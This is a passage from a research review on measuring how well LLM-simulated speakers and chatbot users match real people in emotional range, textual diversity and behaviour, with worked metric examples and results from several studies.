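*Feel the Difference?* also compares speakers with one another by aligning their sessions in time and correlating the clients' valence curves. Pairs of real clients had an average correlation of 0.015, so their moods followed unrelated courses. The average for pairs of simulated clients was 0.215, which is still weak but means that they tended to cheer up or despair at the same stages of therapy. Simulated speakers can therefore change as much as people do and still be too alike, because they change in similar ways.

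Arousal may also change in the wrong direction. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) compared generated sessions with the same collection of real ones. Valence rose in both, but real speakers became steadily calmer while simulated ones became slightly more excited. The generated sessions had 10 turns and the real ones 60, so the simulated speakers had much less time to calm down.

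### Whether speakers adopt and keep a requested mood

Two studies varied the requested mood systematically. In *AI with Emotions*, Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025) asked nine models ten questions, such as "What does freedom mean to you?", in each of twelve moods. The moods were evenly spaced around Russell's circle and given to the models as numbers. A classifier identified the emotion in each answer, and the researchers compared its direction on the circle with the requested one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one.

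The scores ranged from 0.147 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.542 for GPT-4. A score of 0.5 corresponds to an error of 60 degrees, or two of the twelve steps around the circle. The classifier scored only 0.680 on text whose emotion people had labelled, so GPT-4 may have followed the request better than 0.542 suggests. Describing the moods in words worked about as well as specifying them with numbers. Every requested mood was equally strong, and the score doesn't measure intensity, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can express mild annoyance as well as fury.

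In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues (2025) varied intensity by describing valence and arousal in five steps each, from "very negative" to "very positive" and from "very calm" to "very excited". They tested 12 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, and a separate model scored the replies. Llama 3 8B did best overall when the prompt included examples. Its scores had a rank correlation with the requested mood of 0.75 for valence and 0.59 for arousal. Several other models hardly responded to the requested mood. Replies were generally more pleasant and less excited than requested, and the models toned down extremes.

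The four best models then talked in pairs for 20 rounds. In one test, both speakers were prompted to be very excited, but one was prompted to feel very pleasant and the other very unpleasant. The table shows the gap between their average valence scores.

| Model | First exchange | Last exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 1.4 |

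In three of the four models, the difference nearly disappeared, even though the instruction stayed in the prompt. The initial difference also overstates how well the models adopted the moods, because the researchers wrote each conversation's opening greeting to match the first speaker's mood.

Some convergence is natural, since a cheerful person can lift someone else's mood, but the experiment had no human pairs to show how much convergence is normal. Each result also comes from only ten conversations. Some of these ended early and continued as a string of farewells, which would make the speakers sound alike. All the models in both studies are now old. Still, the finding matters for any simulation in which two chatbots talk to each other, because moods that differ at the start may converge during the conversation.

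### A wider range or a different centre

The effect on spread depends on how strongly speakers respond to differences in the requested mood. As a simple model, suppose that

expressed valence = a + b × requested valence + chance

The constant a shifts the centre of the scores, and b determines how much of the requested spread remains. If the requested moods have a standard deviation of 2 points and b is 0.5, the prompts contribute a standard deviation of only 1 point. A rank correlation does not measure b, because squeezing all the scores towards the middle leaves their order unchanged. The smoothing that Fazzi and colleagues found suggests that b is below 1, and the excess pleasantness suggests that the centre is also shifted.

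Giving every speaker the same mood therefore mainly shifts the centre of the emotional range. Giving speakers different moods widens the range compared with a single fixed mood, at least at the start of a conversation, but by less than the prompts specify.

Even if chatbots show a wider range of emotion, it may not vary the way people's does. In the CANDOR conversations, people's emotion words barely reflected their moods. The best models' valence followed the requested mood far more closely, although the measuring tools differed. People can be miserable and polite, but a chatbot whose prompt says "very negative" is likely to show it. The mood field could then have too much influence on emotional tone, as personal values do on survey answers.

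Few of the studies measured spread among speakers at all:

| Study | Mood in the prompt | Measurement | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues | None | Average sentiment | Written chats |
| Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues | None, only an illness | Share of replies with each emotion | Actors |
| Li and colleagues | Part of the incident summary | Average emotion words, change over time | Safety reports |
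| Wang, Sharma and colleagues | Level of distress | Averages, change within conversations | Counselling |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Attitude to therapy | Averages, change, similarity of speakers' valence curves | Therapy videos |
| Ishikawa and Yoshino | Numbers | Match with the request | None |
| Fazzi and colleagues | Words for scale points | Match with the request, change over time | None |
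| Lin and colleagues | Phrase | Standard deviation among speakers | CANDOR |

Only Lin and colleagues compared the standard deviation of emotion between simulated speakers and people, and their design could not isolate the effect of the mood field. No study appears to have varied mood alone and compared the resulting spread of valence among speakers with that of a human reference group. Until one does, developers can use affective prompts to simulate an angry user, but not to estimate how many real users will be angry or for how long.

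## Measuring repetition across generated texts

A score such as valence or words per turn measures only the trait the researcher chose. Two simulated speakers can have different scores and still begin every conversation with the same sentence. Repetition measures compare the words or meanings of the texts directly. They can give opposite results for the same texts, mainly because some detect repetition within a text and others detect it across texts.

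Suppose that a chatbot asks three people and three simulated speakers how they relax. These invented replies are all seven words long:

| Human speakers | Simulated speakers |
|---|---|
| Yeah, we go fishing. Fishing is great. | Honestly, I love quiet walks after work. |
| No, no, I just stay home mostly. | Honestly, I love quiet evenings after work. |
| My kids, my kids run the house. | Honestly, I love quiet walks after dinner. |

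### Word variety within a text

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Every simulated reply scores 7/7, or 1. The human replies score 6/7, 6/7 and 5/7, an average of 0.81, because each contains a repeated word. By this measure, the simulated speakers are more varied than the human speakers.

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, since words such as "the" recur. MTLD (Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity) reduces this problem. A program reads the text word by word, ends a span when the ratio within it drops below 0.72, and begins a new span at the next word. The score is the average length of the spans. In "My kids, my kids run the house", the ratio drops to 2/3 at the third word, so the first span ends there. Real use requires longer texts, and *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, sets the minimum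 at 20 tokens.

### Words shared between texts

Repetition across speakers can be measured with Distinct-1, the number of different words in all the replies pooled together, divided by the total number of words. The simulated replies have only 9 different words out of 21, for a score of 0.43, while the human replies have 17 different words and score 0.81. Distinct-2 is the same ratio for pairs of neighbouring words, and it is 0.50 for the simulated replies and 0.94 for the human ones. *TalkMatrix* (2026), a study of generated character dialogue, does not count pairs that cross from one dialogue into the next, and the figures here follow the same rule.

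Self-BLEU adapts a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a translation's sequences of one, two, three and four words also occur in reference translations, and combines the four shares as a geometric mean. (It also penalizes texts that are too short.) Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, used the other generated texts as the references. In the first simulated reply, all the single words and pairs occur in the other two replies, as do 4 of the 5 triples and 3 of the 4 four-word sequences:

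BLEU = (1 × 1 × 4/5 × 3/4)^(1/4) = 0.88

The other two simulated replies score 0.49 and 0.81, so Self-BLEU is 0.73. The human replies share no words, so their Self-BLEU is 0. Some programs compare the texts in pairs instead, which would give 0.58 for the simulated replies. Scores from different programs may therefore not be comparable.

Self-repetition counts only longer phrases. For each four-word sequence in a text, a program counts how many other texts contain it. It adds up the counts, adds 1 and takes the logarithm. The counts for the first simulated reply are 2, 1, 1 and 0, which gives log 5, or 1.61. The average score is 1.44 for the simulated replies and 0 for the human ones.

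The compression ratio is the size of all the texts combined divided by their size after compression. Programs such as gzip save space by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. In a simplified version, each word or pointer counts as one unit, and a pointer replaces each repeated phrase. The second simulated reply shrinks to three units (a pointer to "Honestly, I love quiet", the word "evenings" and a pointer to "after work") and the third to two. The simulated replies' 21 words become 12 units, a ratio of 1.75, compared with 21/20, or 1.05, for the human replies.

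Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, also compressed the texts after replacing each word with its part of speech. This detects repeated sentence patterns even if the words differ, as in "quiet walks after work" and "cold beer after lunch". On news summaries, this score showed more differences between human and generated text than the others they tried. They recommend reporting the compression ratios for both words and parts of speech, along with self-repetition and Self-BLEU, because these measures overlap little.

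### Similarity of meaning

A fourth simulated speaker might reply, "Strolling once the office closes relaxes me," which shares no words with "Honestly, I love quiet walks after work" but means nearly the same thing. Researchers detect such repetition by turning each text into an embedding and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) does this for 50 responses to each query, or 1,225 pairs, and also compares responses from different models.

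The average dissimilarity between pairs of replies is a poor measure for detecting duplicates. A collection of 10 replies that have nothing in common, each occurring ten times, has a tenth as many different replies as a collection of 100 that have nothing in common. Yet its mean dissimilarity is only slightly lower, 0.90 instead of 0.99, if the average includes each reply's comparison with itself.

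The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from measures of biological diversity, is 100 for the first collection and 10 for the second. It is an effective number of different items. The calculation starts from an n-by-n matrix of similarities, with 1 for each text's similarity to itself, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ of the result add up to 1, and

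Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ × log λ)

The score is 1 if all n texts are identical and n if no two are alike, since every eigenvalue is then 1/n. The participation ratio is also an effective number based on eigenvalues, but it uses their squares.

For the invented replies, the share of words two replies have in common can stand in for embedding similarity. The first simulated reply shares 6 of its 7 words with each of the other two, which share 5 of 7 with each other. The eigenvalues are 0.874, 0.095 and 0.031, so the Vendi score is 1.57, and the three simulated speakers count as about one and a half. The human replies score 3. Friedman and Dieng obtained a score of 4.88 for five picture captions written by different people, but only about 3 for five that a model generated using a standard search method.

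| Measure | What it detects | Human replies | Simulated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Different words within a reply | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-1 | Different words in the collection | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Distinct-2 | Different word pairs in the collection | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Self-BLEU | Word sequences shared by replies | 0 | 0.73 |
| Self-repetition | Four-word phrases shared by replies | 0 | 1.44 |
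| Compression ratio (simplified) | Repeated phrases anywhere | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| Mean similarity | Average likeness of two replies | 0 | 0.81 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different replies | 3 | 1.57 |

Random noise would get a very high Vendi score, so a high score does not mean that texts are humanlike. The score also depends on the embedding. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, and how far apart the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly by diversity. They advise against mean pairwise distance because several other measures did better. Graph Entropy, which first links the texts in a network, did best overall, and they suggest the Vendi score as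 the next choice.

Mean pairwise distance did much better with some embedding models than with others. The measures could not detect variety in topic when they used an embedding trained to represent writing style. A study of simulated speakers may therefore need two embeddings, one for what speakers talk about and one for how they talk.

### The length problem

Longer texts look more repetitive on most of these measures, even when people wrote them. Shaib and colleagues compared 500 news articles, averaging 452 words, with human summaries averaging 52. The compression ratio was 2.62 for the articles and 2.28 for the summaries, and self-repetition was 6.22 for the articles and 3.84 for the summaries. They then cut every text to the length of the shortest one about the same article. The compression ratios moved closer together, to 2.27 for the articles and 2.19 for the summaries, and the gap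 in self-repetition disappeared. Summaries by six models, including GPT-4, still had higher compression ratios than the human summaries, at 2.29 or above, so length did not explain that difference.

Truncation discards any repetition that comes late in a text. In conversations, it also keeps the openings, which are mostly greetings and probably the most repetitive part. Taking a fixed-length passage from the middle would be better.

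Researchers can also ask the model for replies as long as the human ones, or compare each text only with others of the same length. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) takes the second approach, ranking each text by decile among texts of equal length. The human and model pools must also contain the same number of texts, because a larger pool has a lower share of distinct words and can have a higher Vendi score from its size alone.

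### Varied words in similar conversations

Generated conversations often have more word variety than human ones. Gody, Goudy and Tawfik (2025), in *ConvoGen*, had GPT-4o write scenarios for groups of personas and then had chatbots act them out. Across their ten experiments, the average MTLD of a conversation was between 80 and 129, compared with 50 to 63 in three collections of human conversations. Many of the generated conversations were much longer, but in two experiments the chatbots used the personas from PERSONA-CHAT, in which paid volunteers had chatted in the role of a described person. There the lengths were closer:

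| Conversations | Average words | Mean MTLD | Standard deviation of MTLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSONA-CHAT, human | 198 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Generated, one fixed example scenario | 190 | 80.1 | 20.1 |
| Generated, changing example scenarios | 153 | 84.4 | 19.2 |

The generated conversations scored about 60% higher with almost the same number of words. Their scores also varied more between conversations, but only in proportion to the higher average.

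These results don't show whether the conversations differed from one another. Gody and colleagues introduced the changing examples to stop the model from following a template, and took the rise in MTLD from 80.1 to 84.4 as a sign that this worked. But they computed MTLD separately for each conversation, so 960 copies of one conversation could have scored just as well.

Newer models also have varied vocabularies. In *SlopBench*, every model had a higher average MTLD, a measure of word variety, than the matching human texts in every kind of writing (72 comparisons). For emails, where lengths were most similar, the models scored from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5) and people scored 101.5. Mistral Large had middling word variety among the models but scored 91.2 for repeated openings. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro and Maloney (2025) found that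 ChatGPT-4.5 had more word variety than older ChatGPT models, although it wrote less, and concluded that the newer models were less humanlike in this respect.

A word-listing task separates variety within each list from variety across participants almost completely. In a phonemic fluency test, a participant names as many words as possible that begin with a given letter, without repeats. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compares the lists of human and simulated participants. Across the whole group, even the most varied models produced fewer than half as many different words as people did. GPT-5.2 produced between 139 and 158, depending on how much it reasoned. Simulated participants could avoid repeats within their own lists while still listing the same words as one another.

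In dialogue, the difference can be smaller. Wan, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues*, compared 3,000 generated psychiatric interviews in Chinese with interviews of 1,731 real patients. Word entropy, which is higher when words are used more evenly, was slightly higher in the generated interviews, at 0.597 against 0.588. But the generated interviews were also more alike, with a mean embedding similarity of 0.206 against 0.134, perhaps because they all followed the same diagnostic protocol. In a small English set, the generated interviews also had higher word entropy than the real ones, but they were slightly less alike.

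### Short and detailed personas

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether personas reduce repetition across texts. They first compared four collections of instructions for training chatbots. People wrote the instructions in two collections, and in the other two a model wrote what a persona from PersonaHub might ask. The persona-based instructions were more repetitive on all five measures, with compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, compared with 2.58 and 2.47 for the human-written instructions. Kambhatla and colleagues do not report the lengths of these instructions, and differences in length could account for part of the gap.

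Their main experiment used 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 detailed personas, such as "a savvy talent agent specializing in representing independent film directors". The short personas kept only the first clause, here "a savvy talent agent". Llama-3.3-70B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 answered every prompt as each persona and once without a persona. This makes 10,000 answers per model for each kind of persona, though the paper gives 100,000. In a further condition, the instructions limited each answer to the length of a human answer to the same prompt, rounded up to the next ten words.

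To score the personas, the researchers randomly assigned a different one to each prompt and measured repetition over the resulting 100 answers. They did this 100 times and averaged the results. For comparison, the human answers had a compression ratio of 2.51 and a self-repetition score of 0.55.

| | Compression ratio: no persona | Short | Detailed | Self-repetition: no persona | Short | Detailed |
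|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 1.89 | 2.39 | 2.50 |
| Llama, word limit | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek, word limit | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Personas made DeepSeek's answers compress less and share fewer four-word phrases. They also raised its n-gram diversity, the sum of the Distinct scores for one to four words, from 3.15 to 3.23 with short personas and 3.26 with detailed ones. With personas, Llama's answers compressed slightly less but shared more four-word phrases. The word limit lowered Llama's compression ratio by 0.20, about three times as much as a persona did. With both a limit and a persona, Llama matched the human compression ratio. Without a limit or a persona, DeepSeek's answers already compressed less than the human ones but shared more four-word phrases,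 with a self-repetition score of 0.86 compared with 0.55 for humans.

Detailed personas did little better than short ones. The extra details may have been irrelevant, since a talent agent's specialty has little to do with most creative-writing prompts. In the European survey, by contrast, the facts that widened the spread of answers were closely related to the questions.

Kambhatla and colleagues also measured how difficult the answers were to read, using two scales that correspond roughly to school grades. On one scale, the standard deviation was 2.22 grades with detailed personas and 1.80 with short ones for DeepSeek, and 2.52 and 2.25 for Llama. Levene's test found no significant difference in spread in any comparison. But if each of the 100 personas contributed one score, the test would miss a true difference of 20% at least half the time, so the result does not rule out a modest effect.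 DeepSeek's answers varied most in length without personas and least with detailed ones.

The design provides little evidence about variation in a simulated population, because each set of 100 answers came from 100 different prompts, and much of the variety in a set comes from the prompts. The 10,000 answers could be used to test this by comparing all 100 personas' answers to the same prompt, then repeating the comparison for the other prompts. The closest result in the paper is that DeepSeek's answers to the same prompt with detailed and short personas had a mean embedding similarity of 0.79. Similarity was higher for longer prompts, which leave less room for the persona to affect the answer. It is hard to tell how high 0.79 is without knowing the similarity between repeated answers by one persona, or between answers by unrelated personas.

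### Generated medical dialogues with a humanlike spread

In *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, Stolte and Fetzer (2026) report a more favourable result for generated dialogue. They produced German conversations between clinicians and patients about sexually transmitted infections. For each conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash first filled in a medical form, and GPT-5-mini then wrote a dialogue that would lead to that form. The program randomly chose the conversation style, setting, patient profile, level of health knowledge and two personas, and used the form to plan the order of topics. An earlier version had neither the random choices nor the topic plan.

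They averaged the sentence embeddings of each conversation and computed the participation ratio of the resulting points, using 51 conversations from every source:

| Conversations | Language | Participation ratio | Range in repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, simpler version | German | 9.2 | only one sample |
| Generated, full version | German | 23.3 | 20.3–26.3 |
| MedDialog, real patients and doctors | English | 24.3 | 21.2–27.1 |
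| PriMock57, clinicians and role-players | English | 18.3 | 17.6–19.2 |

By this measure, the full version was about as varied as the human collections. The ratio depends on sample size, rising for the full version from 23.3 with 51 conversations to 41.5 with 401. Using 51 conversations from each source controls for sample size but not for length, as the generated conversations averaged 71 sentences and the MedDialog exchanges about 8. With 401 full-length conversations, MedDialog had the higher ratio, 53.0 to 41.5. When Stolte and Fetzer used only 8 sentences from each generated conversation, the generated conversations had the higher ratio, at 59.3. They conclude that the ratio can't be used to rank the two collections. The sources also differ in language and medical subject, and Stolte and Fetzer used only one embedding model.

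The comparison between the two generated versions is more reliable because both are in German and their average lengths are closer, at 846 and 652 words. Mean pairwise distance would have given the opposite result. It was 0.089 for the simpler version and 0.076 for the full one, because the simpler conversations were slightly further apart on average but differed in fewer ways.

Stolte and Fetzer trained a small model to fill in the form from a conversation, using 51 dialogues from either the full version or the simpler one, and tested it on 28 acted conversations. The model filled in 64.8% of the fields correctly after training on the full version's dialogues, 57.5% after training on the simpler version's, and 52.5% without training. The simpler dialogues came from an earlier draft of the form, which may explain some of the difference.

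The participation ratio measures how many directions conversations vary in, but not which directions. The ratios for generated and real conversations could therefore be equal even if the generated ones differed mainly in setting and style, which the program drew at random, and the real ones differed mainly in what was wrong with the patient.

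## Comparing the behaviour of simulated and real chatbot users

Researchers check whether simulated users behave like real ones by sorting both kinds of conversation into the same categories and comparing how often each category occurs. The largest such comparison, from 2026, found very little difference between two sets of real chatbot users, but a clear gap between real users and each of 24 simulators.

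### An early test on single replies

Earlier work compared simulated users with particular people. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's chatbots through a public website. They gave nine open models a person's first message and the chatbot's answer, and asked them to write the person's next message or indicate that the person would end the conversation. Running each model with 46 prompts on 2,000 English conversations produced 828,000 simulated replies. They scored the real and simulated replies on 21 measures, such as length, politeness and parts of speech, and correlated the two sets of scores.

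The correlations were low for every model. But people who attempted the same task did better than the models only on sentence structure, not on vocabulary, meaning or style. The low correlations therefore partly reflect how hard it is to guess what a stranger will type next.

The models in the study continued the conversation in 87% to 99% of cases, largely regardless of what the real person had done. They were worse at predicting departures than a rule that ended half of the conversations at random. Their replies also varied little from one conversation to the next, so the models most resembled people who wrote like a chatbot, politely and with few typing errors.

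Comparing whole populations avoids the guessing problem, because no simulated user has to match a particular person.

### Missed and invented behaviour

Suppose that every user either gives terse commands, makes detailed requests, or thanks the chatbot profusely, and that hardly any real users do the last.

| | Real users | Simulator A | Simulator B | Simulator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse commands | 50% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
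| Detailed requests | 49% | 98% | 25% | 49% |
| Effusive thanks | 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Forward KL | | 1.62 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| Backward KL | | 0.64 | 1.61 | 1.92 |
| Jensen–Shannon | | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Simulator A misses a common human behaviour, B invents one that is rare among people, and C does both. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence distinguishes these faults. If P is the share of real users in a category and Q is the share of simulated users, then

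forward KL = sum over categories of P × log(P / Q)

backward KL = sum over categories of Q × log(Q / P)

Forward KL is large when many real users behave in a way that few simulated users do. For simulator A, terse commands add 0.50 × log(0.50/0.01), or 1.96, to forward KL, and detailed requests subtract 0.34. Backward KL is large when simulated users often do what real users rarely do.

Either divergence becomes infinite if one group has nobody in a category that the other group uses. Researchers prevent this by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every share. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence needs no smoothing, because it compares each group with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

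JS = ½ KL(P from M) + ½ KL(Q from M)

With natural logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.693 for distributions with no overlap. It treats missed and invented behaviour alike, so A and B get the same score.

### From conversations to clusters

Real conversations do not come with such categories. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, derived them from the data:

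1. A language model, Qwen3.5-122B, describes the user's behaviour in each conversation on six facets, leaving out the subject of the conversation.
2. The researchers compute an embedding of the combined description.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
4. The researchers compute the divergences from each group's share of every cluster.

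Four facets cover the whole conversation: how users make requests, how they respond to answers, how much context they give, and their communication style. The other two label the dialogue acts in each message, or what the message does in the conversation. DAMSL (Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers) records whether a message advances the task, what the user wants from the listener, and how the message relates to what came before. A simpler scheme, adapted from the Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) dataset, has 12 labels such as inform, request and thank. Under this scheme, "No, give me another option" counts as both rejecting a suggestion and asking for alternatives.

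Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. GPT-4o had summarized the user's goal in each one. Each of 24 simulators pursued these goals in new conversations with Qwen3.5-122B as the assistant. The simulators were seven closed models, 15 open ones, and two that other researchers had trained to imitate users.

The simulators received a goal but no persona. Their prompt did not specify age, sex, occupation or mood, and it gave every simulated user the same general advice that people make typing errors, are lazy about typing and spread information over several messages. The study therefore measures the gap between simulated and real users when the simulators have not been assigned demographic traits or emotions. As a baseline, Mehri and colleagues paired each real conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal.

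### The gap from real users

The table gives the JS divergence from the real users for some of the 24 simulators.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained to imitate users) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| UserLM-8b (trained to imitate users) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
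| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

The baseline distance between two groups of real users is about as low as it could be, because two random samples of 5,000 from the same population would differ by about 0.026 if all 500 clusters were equally common. In coding, the best simulators are about nine times as far from the real users as other real users are. Every simulator did worse in writing than in coding.

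Larger models were not reliably better at simulating users. Only the Gemma and gpt-oss families improved consistently with size, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 came closer to real users than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The two trained simulators matched the best closed models with only about 8 billion parameters. UserLM-8b had the best score in writing, but its developers had trained it on WildChat, so its training data may have included the test conversations. Mehri and colleagues mention no such overlap for humanlm-opinion.

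The study also reports forward and backward KL, which are almost equal for most simulators. For GPT-5.4 in coding, they are 0.261 and 0.265. This does not show that GPT-5.4 misses as much behaviour as it invents, because the KL values must include heavy smoothing that the JS values do not. Without smoothing, JS cannot exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL values, which would be 0.13 here, but the reported JS is 0.248. *Mine, Sample, Render*, which reuses this method, gives a smoothing formula of this kind for one of its other experiments, averaging each share with 1 divided by the number of categories. For simulator A above, this would reduce forward KL from 1.62 to 0.18 and backward KL from 0.64 to 0.15, hiding most of the difference between missing and inventing behaviour.

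To see what the clusters contained, Mehri and colleagues extracted the most distinctive words from the descriptions for Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding. The simulator reproduced problem-solving behaviour well, such as rejecting a proposed solution or asking for an alternative. It missed terse, businesslike commands and added enthusiasm, gratitude, greetings and farewells that real users did not express. Several phrases from the missed clusters, such as "response lack" and "did respond" (the analysis had removed common words such as "not"), suggest that some real users sent a request and never wrote back. If so, simulated users' tendency to keep conversations going, which Ivey and colleagues found in 2024, persists in much newer models.

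Many simulators also resembled one another. In 30% of comparisons between two simulators, the JS divergence was below 0.10, far lower than either simulator's divergence from real users. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the divergence from real users to 0.226 in coding and 0.459 in writing. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, did worse than using Gemma alone.

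### Good requests, wrong manner

Mehri and colleagues repeated the analysis for each facet separately. These are the JS divergences for coding:

| Facet | Other real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | humanlm-opinion | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.180 | 0.229 |
| Context | 0.029 | 0.202 | 0.222 | 0.270 | 0.242 |
| Responses | 0.032 | 0.279 | 0.302 | 0.341 | 0.408 |
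| DAMSL dialogue acts | 0.026 | 0.425 | 0.429 | 0.430 | 0.431 |
| Communication style | 0.028 | 0.550 | 0.417 | 0.527 | 0.356 |
| SGD dialogue acts | 0.321 | 0.676 | 0.627 | 0.591 | 0.505 |

The simulators came closest to people in how they made requests and gave context, both of which depend heavily on the goal they were given. They did much worse on communication style and dialogue acts. On style, 17 of the 24 simulators scored above 0.6, so their distributions hardly overlapped with the human one.

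Mehri and colleagues conclude that the trained simulators have their largest advantage on the difficult facets. This is true of UserLM-8b on style and of both trained simulators on the SGD labels, but neither did better than GPT-5.4 on the DAMSL acts in coding.

The SGD results need particular caution, because even two groups of real users differed by 0.321. Mehri and colleagues infer that simulators miss part of the human variety of dialogue acts, because forward KL exceeds backward KL on this facet in coding. But the comparison between real users has the same imbalance, 0.630 against 0.414, so the imbalance can't be a sign of simulation.

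### Why raw conversations look alike

It would be simpler to embed the conversations themselves and skip the descriptions. Mehri and colleagues tried this, and most of the gap in coding disappeared:

| JS divergence, coding | Whole conversations | User's messages only | Behaviour descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.042 | 0.071 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.248 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.059 | 0.109 | 0.246 |
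| UserLM-8b | 0.170 | 0.160 | 0.349 |

An embedding of raw text mainly reflects its topic. Each simulated user had a real user's goal, so if 40 real people wanted help with a spreadsheet formula, 40 simulated users did too. The two sets of conversations then fill the same clusters in the same proportions, even if the users behave very differently. The models' ranking also depends on what is compared, with Claude Haiku 4.5 appearing closest to people on whole conversations and furthest from them on behaviour. In conversations about writing, the raw text already differed by 0.28 to 0.43, perhaps because real users paste in drafts that a summary of their goal leaves out.

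A larger gap doesn't prove that the descriptions are the better measure, because a language model wrote them and may describe machine-written messages differently from human ones even when the behaviour is the same. To check the clusters, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 graduate students 25 sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The students found the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This is good evidence that the clusters group similar descriptions, but not that the descriptions were accurate, because the students never saw the conversations.

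The ranking of the simulators changed little when other parts of the method were varied. Its rank correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.95 with other clustering algorithms, and at least 0.94 with 50 to 2,000 clusters. Rankings from three embedding models had correlations of at least 0.80 with each other. Mehri and colleagues do not report testing a different model to write the descriptions, and the size of the gap could still vary even if the ranking is stable.

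A simple classifier trained on the embedded descriptions also distinguished real users from simulated ones in 91% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the simulator. Accuracy was high even for simulators with a modest JS divergence, because real and simulated users in the same cluster can still differ slightly but consistently.

### What else could cause the gap

Part of the gap may come from the chatbot rather than the simulated user. The real users talked to OpenAI's older models, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B. People who get better answers have less to correct and more reason to thank the chatbot. The baseline does not control for this, because the real users in both groups talked to the older models. Having the simulators continue real conversations from a fixed point, as Ivey and colleagues did, would remove the difference.

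*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) uses that design to test how users react when a chatbot disputes a position they stated as their own. Starting from the same points in WildChat conversations, the paper's main GPT simulator changed its rate of pushback far less than real users did and tended to repeat the request instead. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators were closer to real users.

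The short goal is another possible cause, since it omits other things the real user knew or wanted. JS divergence depends too much on the setup to compare values across studies. *Mine, Sample, Render* used the same 5,000 coding conversations, but with vaguer goals that had no copied code or detailed requirements, and with GPT-5.4 as the assistant. In that setup, GPT-5.5 had a JS divergence of 0.517, about twice the figure for its predecessor GPT-5.4 in the earlier study.

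In *Mine, Sample, Render*, personas from PersonaHub raised the divergence for four of the five simulators (from 0.517 to 0.537 for GPT-5.5) and lowered it slightly for the fifth, Kimi K2.6.

Describing how a user behaves is more promising than describing who the user is. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used a model to summarize both the task and the user's behaviour in 700 conversations. Simulated users given only the task had a JS divergence of 0.389 from the originals, and adding the behaviour lowered it to 0.315. Each summary came from the same conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce, so the comparison tests how much the task omits but doesn't test whether a simulator can predict an unfamiliar user.

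The true gaps are also smaller than these figures. With only 700 conversations in 500 equally common clusters, two samples from the same population would differ by about 0.22 by chance.

These comparisons use one conversation per person, so they do not show how much of the variation is stable across a person's conversations. The same follow-up study gives some evidence that part of it is. GPT-5.4 mini read one conversation and had to choose which of four others was by the same user. It was right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

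### Measures for users of AI agents

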